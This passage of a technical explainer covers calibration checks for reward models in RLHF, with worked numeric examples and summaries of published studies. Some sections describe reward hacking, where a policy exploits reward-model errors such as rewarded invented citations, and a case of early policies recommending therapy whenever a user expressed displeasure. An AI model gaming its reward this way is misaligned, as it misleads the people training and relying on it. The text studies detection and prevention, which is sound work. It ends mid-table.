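In some ensembles, disagreement is meant to represent differences between people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of members that prefer a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 65% of annotators choose $A$, members with 65% of the voting weight should score $A$ higher.

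With plenty of data, every member of a bootstrap ensemble would learn a probability near 0.65 for this pair, so all of them would rank $A$ first and their disagreement would be close to zero.

| Pair | Bootstrap ensemble | Pairwise calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Contested, with many similar training pairs | Probabilities agree, and all members vote for $A$ | Votes split like the annotators |
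| Clear, with few similar training pairs | Probabilities differ, and votes may split | Nearly all members should vote for $A$ |

The training procedure is designed to create the split. The first member is trained on the share of annotators who chose each response. The second is trained on the gap between those shares and the first member's votes, and each later member is trained on the gap that remains. If the first member votes for $A$ on the 65% pair, it overstates support for $A$ by 35 percentage points, which pushes the second member towards $B$. After adding each member, the procedure adjusts the members' voting weights.

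Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight members on four datasets with several judgements per pair. They measured each ensemble's error as the squared difference between its members' vote share and the annotators', and compared it with the lowest error possible for a single model, which casts one vote per pair. If 65% of annotators prefer one response, a single model's error on that pair is at least $0.35^2$, or about 0.12. Ensembles of two to four members had a lower average error than the single-model minimum, and the improvement levelled off at about six members.

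The single model is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its output is limited to a choice of one response or the other. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a preference probability of 0.65 would match the annotators' vote share exactly. Unlike a single model, the ensemble provides several different scoring functions, each of which can be used to train a separate policy. Its members ranked new responses differently, but they don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, since many different mixtures of opinions produce the same vote shares.

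The split also depends on how well the annotators judge. If four in ten annotators miss the off-by-one error, a pairwise calibrated ensemble should give the faulty function 40% of its votes, so the pair would look contested even though careful judges agree on it. The members of a bootstrap ensemble trained on the same votes would instead all give the correct function a probability of about 0.6.

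## Finding overconfidence on subtle pairs: a worked example

A reward model can look calibrated on its full test set and still be badly overconfident on subtle pairs. This example shows how a developer can find the error and trace its cause. The numbers are invented, except those credited to a named study.

The test set has 1,000 pairs, each with one label from a careful annotator. Before scoring any pairs, the developer marked 400 as subtle, because their responses were nearly the same in wording or quality, and the other 600 as clear. The reward model gives every pair a margin of 1.39, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.80. Real margins vary, but these pairs could be one bin of a real calibration curve.

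### Two errors that cancel out

| Pairs | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 80% | 90% ± 2 | Underconfident by 10 points |
| Subtle | 400 | 80% | 65% ± 5 | Overconfident by 15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% ± 2 | None |

The calibration curve for all pairs is a single point on the diagonal, with an ECE of zero. The plot of accuracy against margin looks as good, since the expected accuracy at a margin of 1.39 is 80%. Narrower bins wouldn't help, because every pair has the same confidence. Only the accuracy by category shows the problem. The 15-point gap is also too large to be chance. If the model were calibrated on subtle pairs, its accuracy on 400 of them would fall below 76% only about once in 40 test sets.

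The errors cancel because the model is underconfident by 10 points on 600 clear pairs and overconfident by 15 points on 400 subtle ones. With 200 clear pairs and 800 subtle ones, the same model would be 70% accurate and look overconfident by 10 points overall.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* describes the same effect in weather forecasts. One forecast gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives 40%, 30% and 30%. Suppose both forecasts are equally common, and it rains on 20% of days with the first and 40% of days with the second. It then rains on 30% of all these days, so the rain forecast looks perfectly calibrated even though it is off by 10 percentage points in both groups.

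In 2022, Bai and colleagues found three confident errors that no way of dividing their held-out pairs could have revealed, because the held-out pairs included none of that kind. The model's margins matched its accuracy on those pairs, but they, like the training pairs, contained only text written by language models. The errors came from a separate evaluation set, where the model scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

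These errors were easy for people to miss too. Bai and colleagues cite a mean human score of 75% on that evaluation set, compared with their model's 86%. In the worst case, the answer about US elections gave the wrong total number of electors, 270, and then gave the number a candidate needed as at least 250, "nearly all electors". The second claim follows sensibly from the first, so the answer is consistent as well as fluent.

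Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on pairs where both responses scored highly, and fell further as they raised the minimum score. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together. The last reason doesn't imply overconfidence, because a calibrated model should be less accurate where its margins are small. A developer would need to compare the model's accuracy with its confidence at each minimum score to find out whether it was also overconfident on these pairs.

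### Sorting hard pairs from contested ones

The 65% accuracy on subtle pairs could mean that the model misses real differences or that the annotators disagree. To find out, the developer asks ten more careful annotators to judge each of the 400 pairs. On 200 pairs, 95% of annotators on average choose the same response, so these pairs are hard. On the other 200, only 60% do, so these are contested.

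Ten votes per pair are enough to sort most pairs correctly. If the developer calls a pair hard when at least nine of the ten annotators agree, they will mislabel about 9% of the hard pairs as contested and 5% of the contested pairs as hard. If they instead collect five votes and require at least four to agree, they will mislabel 42% of the contested pairs as hard. The rest of the example assumes perfect sorting.

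| | Hard pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement rate, which limits accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 72% ± 6 | 58% ± 7 |
| Accuracy missing | 23 points | 2 points |
| Confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 8 points | 22 points |
| Margin that matches the agreement rate | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Actual margin | 1.39 | 1.39 |

On the contested pairs, the model is almost as accurate as possible, but its margin should be about 0.4 instead of 1.4. The extra margin matters in policy training because, with the usual penalty for departing from the original language model, the best policy multiplies the original odds between two responses by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the margin and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the more popular response by 2.25. A margin of 1.39 multiplies them by 16, so the policy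 would almost stop writing a response that 40% of people prefer.

*RewardBench 2* includes margins in its Ties score for a similar reason. A policy should gain more reward by replacing a wrong answer with a right one than by favoring one right answer over another, because favoring one only makes its answers less varied.

On the hard pairs, the model's main problem is accuracy. Its measured accuracy is 72%, and one label in 20 favours the worse response, so it must rank the better response first on about 74% of these pairs. On the other 26%, it gives the better response a preference probability of 0.20, although 95% of careful judges choose that response. Where the model ranks a hard pair correctly, its confidence of 0.80 is too low.

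Confirming that the model is near its limit on contested pairs requires more than one label per pair. Its accuracy of 58% implies that it ranks the popular response first on 90% of them, but the error bar on that estimate is 34 points because each label is almost a coin toss. Scoring the model against all ten votes shrinks the error bar to about 12 points. The extra votes help much less on hard pairs, where the uncertainty comes mostly from the number of pairs tested.

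### Why margins don't identify divisive pairs

Asking ten annotators about every subtle pair is expensive, so a developer might hope to recognise contested pairs by their small reward margins. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets for which they had individual annotators' votes. They measured how often a pair that strongly divided annotators had a smaller margin than a pair annotators agreed on. This measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

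Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. These models are from 2024 and the test sets were small, but the results provide no evidence that a small margin indicates a contested pair.

On MultiPref, the models' average confidence was 0.66 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, compared with roughly 0.8 on both agreed and divisive pairs. Reward models can apparently distinguish, to some extent, between pairs that people find equally good and pairs on which people have strong but opposing preferences.

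A general language model used as a judge showed the same pattern on MultiPref. It named a winner in 74% of the divisive pairs, 73% of the pairs with agreement and 43% of the ties. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner less often in divisive pairs (57%) than in pairs with agreement (65%). Replacing human votes with such a judge would therefore leave many contested pairs among the hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by having the reward model predict both an average score for each response and a variance, which represents how much annotators' opinions of the response vary. People are likely to disagree about two responses with similar averages and large variances. This method raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without reducing accuracy. A related model that predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but its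 accuracy was about 2 points lower.

### Why one temperature repairs neither half

Temperature scaling, which divides every margin by one constant, changes nothing here if the developer fits it to the whole test set. Average confidence already equals accuracy, so the best temperature is 1. Fitting it to the subtle pairs alone gives a temperature of 2.2 and lowers confidence on them to 0.65. The model is then still overconfident by 7 points on the contested pairs and underconfident by 7 on the hard pairs, so the two errors again cancel in the average. Applying this temperature to the clear pairs as well would make the model underconfident on them by 25 points.

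Fitting a separate temperature to each half would remove both gaps between confidence and accuracy. The next table shows the log loss before and after that correction, and the lowest possible loss, which a model reaches by always ranking the popular response first with confidence equal to the agreement rate.

| | Now | With its own temperature | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
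| Contested pairs | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On contested pairs, the right temperature achieves nearly all of the possible improvement. The current loss on these pairs is 0.81, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5, so the model's confidence does more harm than good. On hard pairs, recalibration hardly helps, because a faulty function that scored above a correct one still scores above it afterward.

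The choice of labels can also move the fitted temperature in the wrong direction. Suppose the developer replaces each label with the majority choice of a very large panel. The model usually ranks the popular response first, so its accuracy on contested pairs rises from 58% to 90%. Its accuracy on all subtle pairs rises to 82%, and the overconfidence seems to disappear. A temperature fitted to the contested pairs with these labels would raise the model's confidence on them to 0.90, although only 58% of individual annotators agree with the model.

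*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a small artificial dataset containing two groups of points with unambiguous labels and a third group whose labels were split 70 to 30. Fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE measured against individual labels from 6.3% to 9.6%, mostly because of the group with split labels.

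They found the same bias in a classifier of small photographs, each labelled by many people. The best temperature was 2.0 when fitted to the majority labels and 3.2 when fitted to the full range of human answers. Using one randomly chosen answer per photograph worked as well as using the full range, so a developer can fit the temperature without buying extra votes. Tao and colleagues tested classifiers of images and sentences, not reward models, but the bias comes from the labels and should also affect preference probabilities.

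### What ensemble disagreement adds

For the fourth check, the developer trains a bootstrap ensemble and divides each half of the subtle pairs into the 100 with the least disagreement and the 100 with the most.

| | Accuracy with low disagreement | Accuracy with high disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 80% | 64% | 16 ± 12 |
| Contested pairs | 59% | 57% | 2 ± 14 |
| All subtle pairs | 70% | 61% | 9 ± 9 |

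All these pairs have the same confidence, so any difference in accuracy between high-disagreement and low-disagreement pairs is information that the single model's confidence lacks. Disagreement helps find errors among the hard pairs but not among the contested ones, where accuracy depends mostly on which annotator supplied the label. If the developer doesn't separate the two groups, the difference is no larger than its error bar, and they might conclude that the ensemble was a waste of money.

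High disagreement on a hard pair suggests that new training pairs with the same kind of deciding difference are likely to help. Low disagreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right, since at 80% accuracy the ensemble members share an error on about 17 of the 100 low-disagreement pairs.

Among contested pairs, disagreement between ensemble members helps explain the overconfidence. If the members' margins average 1.4 and vary by only 0.1, all of them learned too large a margin, perhaps because the training data contained only majority labels, and averaging them would leave the margin at about 1.4. If their margins average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1, the single model's margin of 1.4 may be due to chance in its training sample, and the ensemble's average is about right.

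Since low disagreement doesn't distinguish hard pairs from contested ones, the human votes have to come first.

### Choosing a remedy

**More annotators.** Collecting ten votes on each subtle pair takes 4,000 judgements, four times as many as the original labels for the whole test set. The developer can then tell which remedy each half of the problem needs. Extra votes can also improve training. Kaufmann and colleagues' method trains the reward model to give larger margins to pairs with more agreement. Its loss compares pairs with one another, so a unanimous pair should end up with a larger margin than one that split three to one.

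With the four votes per pair in MultiPref, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, averaged over 30 runs. It matched the ordinary model's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. A developer who now buys one vote per pair would still need 2.8 times as many votes, because the method uses four for each pair.

Signals of preference strength that were easier to collect did worse. Annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points of accuracy, which could be chance. The time they took to answer didn't help, perhaps because they also had to write justifications. The language experiments measured accuracy and not calibration, so they don't show that the method reduces overconfidence on contested pairs.

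**Labels as proportions.** If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, its training label can be 0.6 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues proposed such labels for reward models in 2024 and compared labels with two, three and five levels. On RewardBench, five levels raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% and a small Gemma model's from 82.4% to 85.8%. A larger reward model generated the labels, so the test doesn't account for the difficulty of getting good proportions from people.

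Their experiment with ties gives more direct evidence about confidence. Models trained without ties ranked over 92% of held-out pairs correctly, but their log loss against the larger model's probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. Always predicting 0.5 would have given 0.69, so the models were very overconfident despite their accuracy. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60, while accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than 2 points. Training only on ties failed because a model can then reach the lowest loss by giving every response the same score.

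Results with real annotators are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained models on every individual vote, which is almost the same as training on proportional labels, since three votes for one response and one against have the same effect as a label of 0.75. The models became less confident on all kinds of pairs, but their AUROC for finding divisive pairs on MultiPref fell from 0.46 to 0.44. Proportional labels may therefore make a model less confident in general without making it better at identifying divisive pairs.

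Estimating the proportion of people who prefer a response requires either several votes per pair or a different question to annotators. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This adds almost nothing to the cost of annotation, but it relies on each annotator's ability to guess what other people think.

The hard half needs new training pairs in which the difference that makes one answer better is easy to miss. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* built such pairs for testing in 2024. It had a language model answer each question 32 times and checked every answer automatically, for example by running code. It then discarded most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, and paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model.

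The best reward model at the time ranked 69% of these pairs correctly on average and 59% on graduate-level science questions. These results confirm that the procedure produces difficult pairs, but they don't show that training on them reduces confident errors. Labels are inexpensive when a program can check the answer. Other pairs need expert labels, which Fang and colleagues describe as costly and hard to scale for role-playing dialogues.

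To reduce the number of labels needed, Fang and colleagues add unlabelled pairs on which an early reward model is confident, and rewrite many of the others to make the worse response clearly worse. Their final model was 13% better at ranking role-play responses than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In this example, however, adding confident pairs could put the model's confident errors into the training data, and rewriting the others would turn subtle pairs into clear ones.

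A developer can recalibrate each category by fitting a separate temperature to it, using a single random vote per pair. This needs no retraining, but a category with 400 labelled pairs still has an error bar of about 5 points. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) includes a version for preference data that learns a temperature for each group of annotators with shared values. If an annotation belongs to several groups, the model averages their temperatures. The score also depends on the group, so unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this method can rank the same two responses differently for different people.

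For policy training, the category has to depend on the prompt alone. The two responses to a request for a poem can share a temperature because the developer knows the prompt before scoring them. Whether a pair is subtle depends on both responses, so a model that scores one response at a time can't account for it. The developer could still correct the confidence of subtle pairs when filtering data.

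**Abstaining.** If the model can't judge some pairs reliably, the developer can leave them out of the training data or have people judge them. A confidence threshold can't select them here, because every pair has a confidence of 0.80. Leaving out all 400 subtle pairs would raise accuracy to 90% but lose 40% of the data, including every pair from which a policy might learn fine distinctions.

Zhang and colleagues' distributional models offer a more selective but still rough method. If the models' divisiveness scores for contested pairs and for other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.62 means removing half of the contested pairs also removes about a third of the others. In this example, the developer would lose about 270 useful pairs to remove 100 contested ones.

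The method may work better for finding the most extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used the model that predicts ratings to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model acts as the judge, by predicted divisiveness, and they read the top 50. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. Another eight were ambiguous requests. A developer could have people review a short list like this with little effort, but the test doesn't show how many divisive prompts the model missed.

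| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good overall curve, but opposite errors in different categories | Errors cancel in the average | Recalibrate by category of prompt | A few hundred labelled pairs per category |
| Overconfidence on subtle pairs with one label each | Unknown mixture of hard and contested pairs | More annotators | About ten votes per subtle pair |
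| Low agreement, accuracy near its limit, members agree | Training labels hid the split in opinion | Labels as proportions, with recalibration in the meantime | Several votes per training pair, and retraining |
| Low agreement, accuracy near its limit, members disagree | Too few votes on similar pairs | Average the members' predictions and collect more votes | Running several models |
| High agreement, low accuracy, members disagree | Few training examples of the deciding difference | New hard pairs | Automatic checks or expert labels |
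| High agreement, low accuracy, members agree | All members share an error | Abstain until new pairs or a different starting model corrects it | Lost data or human review |

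## Repeating the checks on the policy's outputs

A good result on a fixed test set can stop holding even if the reward model never changes. As the policy learns to write high-scoring responses, its outputs become less like the responses in the test set. High-scoring responses also tend to be closer to one another in quality, and the reward model's training data contain fewer of them. Researchers call this change in the policy's outputs distribution shift.

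### How rare errors become common

Suppose 1% of the original language model's responses cite a source that doesn't exist, and the reward model scores these responses 3 points above similar ones without the citation, although people don't prefer them. Only about 2% of test pairs contain exactly one such response, so the error can lower test accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

As in the worked example, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of such a response by $e^{3/\beta}$:

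| Policy | Responses with an invented source | Pairs where only one response has one |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 2% |
| Trained with $\beta = 1$ | 17% | 28% |
| Trained with $\beta = 0.5$ | 80% | 32% |
| Trained with $\beta = 0.3$ | 99.6% | 1% |

In the last row, nearly every response cites an invented source. Two responses from this policy would rarely differ in that respect, so comparing them would rarely reveal the error. Comparing the policy's responses with the original model's would reveal it.

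Some early policies trained by Bai and colleagues recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The harmlessness data came from crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of two responses. This data taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. The policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. A developer can compare score distributions by category in this way before paying for any labels.

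Accuracy can also be lower on the policy's responses before training has changed the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The response pairs came from the policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for some prompts and from UltraFeedback for the rest. The researchers labeled every pair with the reward model ArmoRM and treated its scores as the truth.

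| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the model in the first row, which is the least accurate on the responses it would have to score in training.

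### Sampling and labelling new pairs

The developer saves copies of the policy, called snapshots, at regular intervals during training. For each of several hundred held-out prompts, the developer samples two responses from each snapshot, using the same sampling settings as in training. These pairs test the reward model on the kind of comparisons that the next training steps depend on. A second set pairs a response from the snapshot with one from the original model, to test whether the policy has really improved.

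Annotators then label a random sample of both sets without knowing which model wrote which response. Mixing in some pairs from the old test set helps, because the annotators may have changed too. Bai and colleagues expected that the quality of their crowdworkers had improved during the project, which complicates comparisons between early and late labels.

The developer reruns the four checks separately for each score level. Raw scores can't define the levels, since a reward model can add any constant to all of a prompt's scores. The developer can instead subtract the average score of several responses from the original model to the same prompt, and use the lower of the pair's two adjusted scores as its level. In this made-up example, the reward model is equally accurate at each level on old and new pairs:

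| Level | Share of old test set | Share of new pairs | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 70% | 5% | 78% | 78% |
| 0 to 2 | 25% | 35% | 74% | 71% |
| Above 2 | 5% | 60% | 70% | 58% |

The model's overconfidence rises from about 1 percentage point on the old test set to 8 on the new pairs only because more of the new pairs are at the highest level. If accuracy at each level stayed the same, the developer could predict the second figure by reweighting the old results, but fresh labels avoid two problems with this method. An old test set of 1,000 pairs would have only 50 at the highest level, so the accuracy measured there would have an error bar of 14 points. The policy's high-scoring responses may also be worse than old responses with equal scores, because training favours whatever the reward model overrates.

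A developer can do part of this check before training by sampling $K$ responses from the original model, selecting the one with the highest reward score, and repeating this with larger $K$. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* did this with 32 automatically checked answers per question. If the share of selected answers that are correct falls as $K$ grows, selecting for higher scores has started to favor errors. Many reward models showed this decline on programming problems.

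### Calibration on selected pairs

The labelled sample should be random because calibration on one set of pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on a selection from it. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, make this argument for language models that act as judges, but it applies to any source of preference probabilities. Let $q$ be the judge's preference probability on a pair, $p$ the share of people who prefer the same response, and $\delta = q - p$ the error. Calibration requires only that the errors average zero among pairs with the same $q$:

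$$\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid q] = 0.$$

For example, a judge might give a probability of 0.7 that people prefer the first response in two equally common kinds of pair, A and B. If people prefer the first response in 60% of A pairs and 80% of B pairs, the judge is perfectly calibrated overall. But if the developer selects pairs for labelling by a rule that draws 90% of them from A, people prefer the first response in only 62% of the selected pairs, and the judge is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

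When a developer labels the pairs with the most ensemble disagreement, a calibration curve drawn from them describes those pairs and not the policy's outputs in general. If every pair had a known, nonzero chance of being selected, weighting each label by the inverse of that chance corrects the curve. A rule that always takes the top 200 pairs gives the other pairs no chance of being selected, so the developer needs a separate random sample.

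Du and colleagues prove that selection can expose hidden errors but don't measure how much calibration worsens. They test a selection method that allows for the judge's bias, using 17 judges and human votes from Chatbot Arena. The resulting policy's expected loss was 29% lower than with a matched method that ignored the bias when selecting pairs. Accuracy on held-out human choices hardly differed, at 58.27% and 58.21%. They measured the policy loss against a reward model fitted to other human votes, so the 29% depends on how well that model represents people's preferences.

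### Accuracy as the policy improved

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on pairs of high-scoring responses, perhaps partly because of the prompts. They shifted each model's scores to the same average, but this doesn't remove differences between prompts, so setting a high minimum score may have selected certain prompts as well as better responses.

Another of their results is easier to interpret because it groups pairs by the model that wrote the responses. The researchers collected comparisons in three stages, first from an early language model, then from the same kind of model with a reward model choosing its best response, and then from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The final reward model, trained on comparisons from all three stages, was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the first stage, 70% on those from the second and 67% on those from the third.

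Training on newer pairs therefore didn't raise accuracy on them to the old level. Bai and colleagues concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart. The third source also supplied the least helpfulness data, with 22,000 comparisons against 44,000 and 52,000 for the others, so the model may have had too few examples. A developer can't detect overconfidence from accuracy alone. With 325 pairs from each source, a developer could barely distinguish 74% from 67%.

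The newer pairs were still useful for training. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first source and another on the same number split equally among all three sources. They trained a policy with each reward model, using identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once.

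### Two reward models trained on separate halves

Fresh labels cost money, so Bai and colleagues also tested robustness without them. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy with the first reward model and used the second only to score the policy's responses.

The two models' scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first half of the data.

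Like members of a bootstrap ensemble, the two models learned from different samples of the same annotators' choices. The difference is that the policy never trained on the second model's scores. To see what the comparison can detect, write $q$ for a response's true quality, $s$ for the error that both models share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the errors specific to each:

$$r_1 = q + s + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + s + e_2, \qquad r_1 - r_2 = e_1 - e_2.$$

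Training pushes $e_1$ up because the policy gains reward from it, but has no such effect on $e_2$. The shared error also raises the policy's reward, but it cancels out of the difference. If the policy improves by 5 points under the first model and 4 under the second, while people's choices imply an improvement of 2.5, the two-model test detects only 1 point of the first model's 2.5-point overestimate. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason.

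The responses in this experiment were also limited to 32 tokens, which left little room for errors such as a preference for long answers. Because each model was trained on only half of the data, it was probably weaker than one trained on all of it.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust, partly because the policies' scores improved more under larger second models. This is weak evidence on its own, because a more accurate model usually has wider margins, so its scores would improve more even if it were just as easy to exploit.

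### Comparing predicted and actual preference

For their final policies, Bai and colleagues also collected new human votes between snapshots. The actual improvement was much smaller than the scores predicted.

A large part of the gap came from the conversations used for testing. During training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation conducted by other models, whereas in the human test, the models being compared wrote every turn. When the researchers scored the responses from the human test instead, the predicted improvement dropped considerably. Using only the reward model's choice in each pair, rather than the size of its scores, made little further difference. Overly wide margins, which temperature scaling could have corrected, therefore don't fully explain the remaining gap.

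Bai and colleagues add that preferences may not follow a single scale. Suppose one snapshot scores 2 points above the original model, and a later snapshot scores 2 points above that one. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the 4-point margin to predict that the later snapshot beats the original 98% of the time. That prediction could be too high even if both 2-point margins are calibrated, so the developer should compare the latest snapshot with the original directly.

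### Penalising disagreement during training

If members disagree more about responses that exploit one member's errors, a developer can build disagreement into the reward. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores of $K$ members: their average, their lowest score, and their average minus a penalty for variance,

$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

For instance, five ensemble members might score one response 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 6.0, and another 3.2, 3.3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.2. The first response has the higher average, 3.6 against 3.2, only because one member scored it 6.0. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 3.1 against 2.9, and by average minus $\lambda$ times the variance, 3.20 against 2.88 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

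In their 2023 experiments, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and each ensemble had five members. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people to label the training pairs and judge the final policies. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

The researchers first used each combined score to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. With reversed labels, choosing by the average eventually led to worse responses according to the large model, but choosing by the lowest score or with the variance penalty did not. The final scores for these two methods were about 75% higher than with a single reward model, and about 30% higher without reversed labels. Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages depend on where the researchers set it, and the absence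 of a decline is more meaningful.

In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its members reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 for departing from the original model prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy considerably worse. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

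Coste and colleagues also repeated the fourth check during training by tracking disagreement on the policy's own responses. With reversed labels, the variance grew by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the average score, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The small increase is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the penalty rewards the policy for responses on which the ensemble members agree, even when they are all wrong. A developer who trains with disagreement should therefore keep at least one reward model out of the ensemble and use it only for checking, like the second model in the split-data test.

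The experiment treated the large reward model's choices as correct, so it didn't test how these methods handle errors in human preferences. Coste and colleagues called for tests with other datasets, larger language models and reward models that are retrained during policy optimization. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensemble members shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately, and taking the lowest score can't remove an error that every member makes. In 2025, Razin and colleagues suggested that ensembles may help in another way, because several reward models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's responses nearly the same reward.

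### Which measures predict training results

Repeating the checks is worthwhile only if their results are related to the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested this in 2024 with nine reward models and one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and a response from a random position in that model's ranking became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a policy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the pairs but not the scores.

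Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between these nine policies and three unmodified models. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the model they started from, but those differences were within the error bars.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy. But with nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, which is too wide to show that the weaker categories are a better guide.

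Some measures of confidence, including a Brier score, also correlated with the votes, but less strongly than accuracy did. They describe how well a reward model ranks 20 chatbots against one another, not whether a preference probability of 0.8 on a single pair is right 80% of the time. The training method used only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would have produced the same pairs and the same policy. This experiment therefore could not have detected any harm from margins that were too wide.

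### Accurate scores that vary too little

In reinforcement learning, the size of the margins does affect the result. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can improve extremely slowly even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The policy learns by making responses with above-average rewards more likely. If its responses to a prompt score 2.49, 2.50, 2.51 and 2.52, the ranking is the same as for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but each update changes the policy much less.

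The relevant quantity is the variance of the reward over the responses the policy would write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such responses:

$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,A)-r(x,B))^2\big].$$

A developer who has already scored pairs from the current policy can compute the variance of the rewards without new labels. Razin and colleagues showed that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time, if everything else stays the same.

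They tested the result with the five reward models from the earlier table and a sixth that ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but with much smaller score differences. After all the scores were put on a common scale, the sixth model's variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Although its accuracy was perfect, training on its scores raised the policy's ArmoRM score more slowly than training on those of less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with some of the imperfect models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores.

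After one pass, the improvement in ArmoRM score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The correlation was strongest, at 0.94, with an average of the two measures. The correlation with accuracy is negative in large part because of the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and could eventually fall.

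Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In a further experiment with public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

For subtle pairs, a small variance can be good or bad. If the policy's responses to a prompt are mostly contested, calibrated margins are small and the policy changes little, which is appropriate. If the responses form hard pairs, small margins slow the policy's progress towards the correct answer. Widening the margins helps only where the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

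### When rescaling affects training

Dividing all scores by a temperature $T$ leaves rankings unchanged, but it can still affect the policy, depending on how the developer uses the scores:

| Use of the scores | Effect of dividing them by $T$ |
|---|---|
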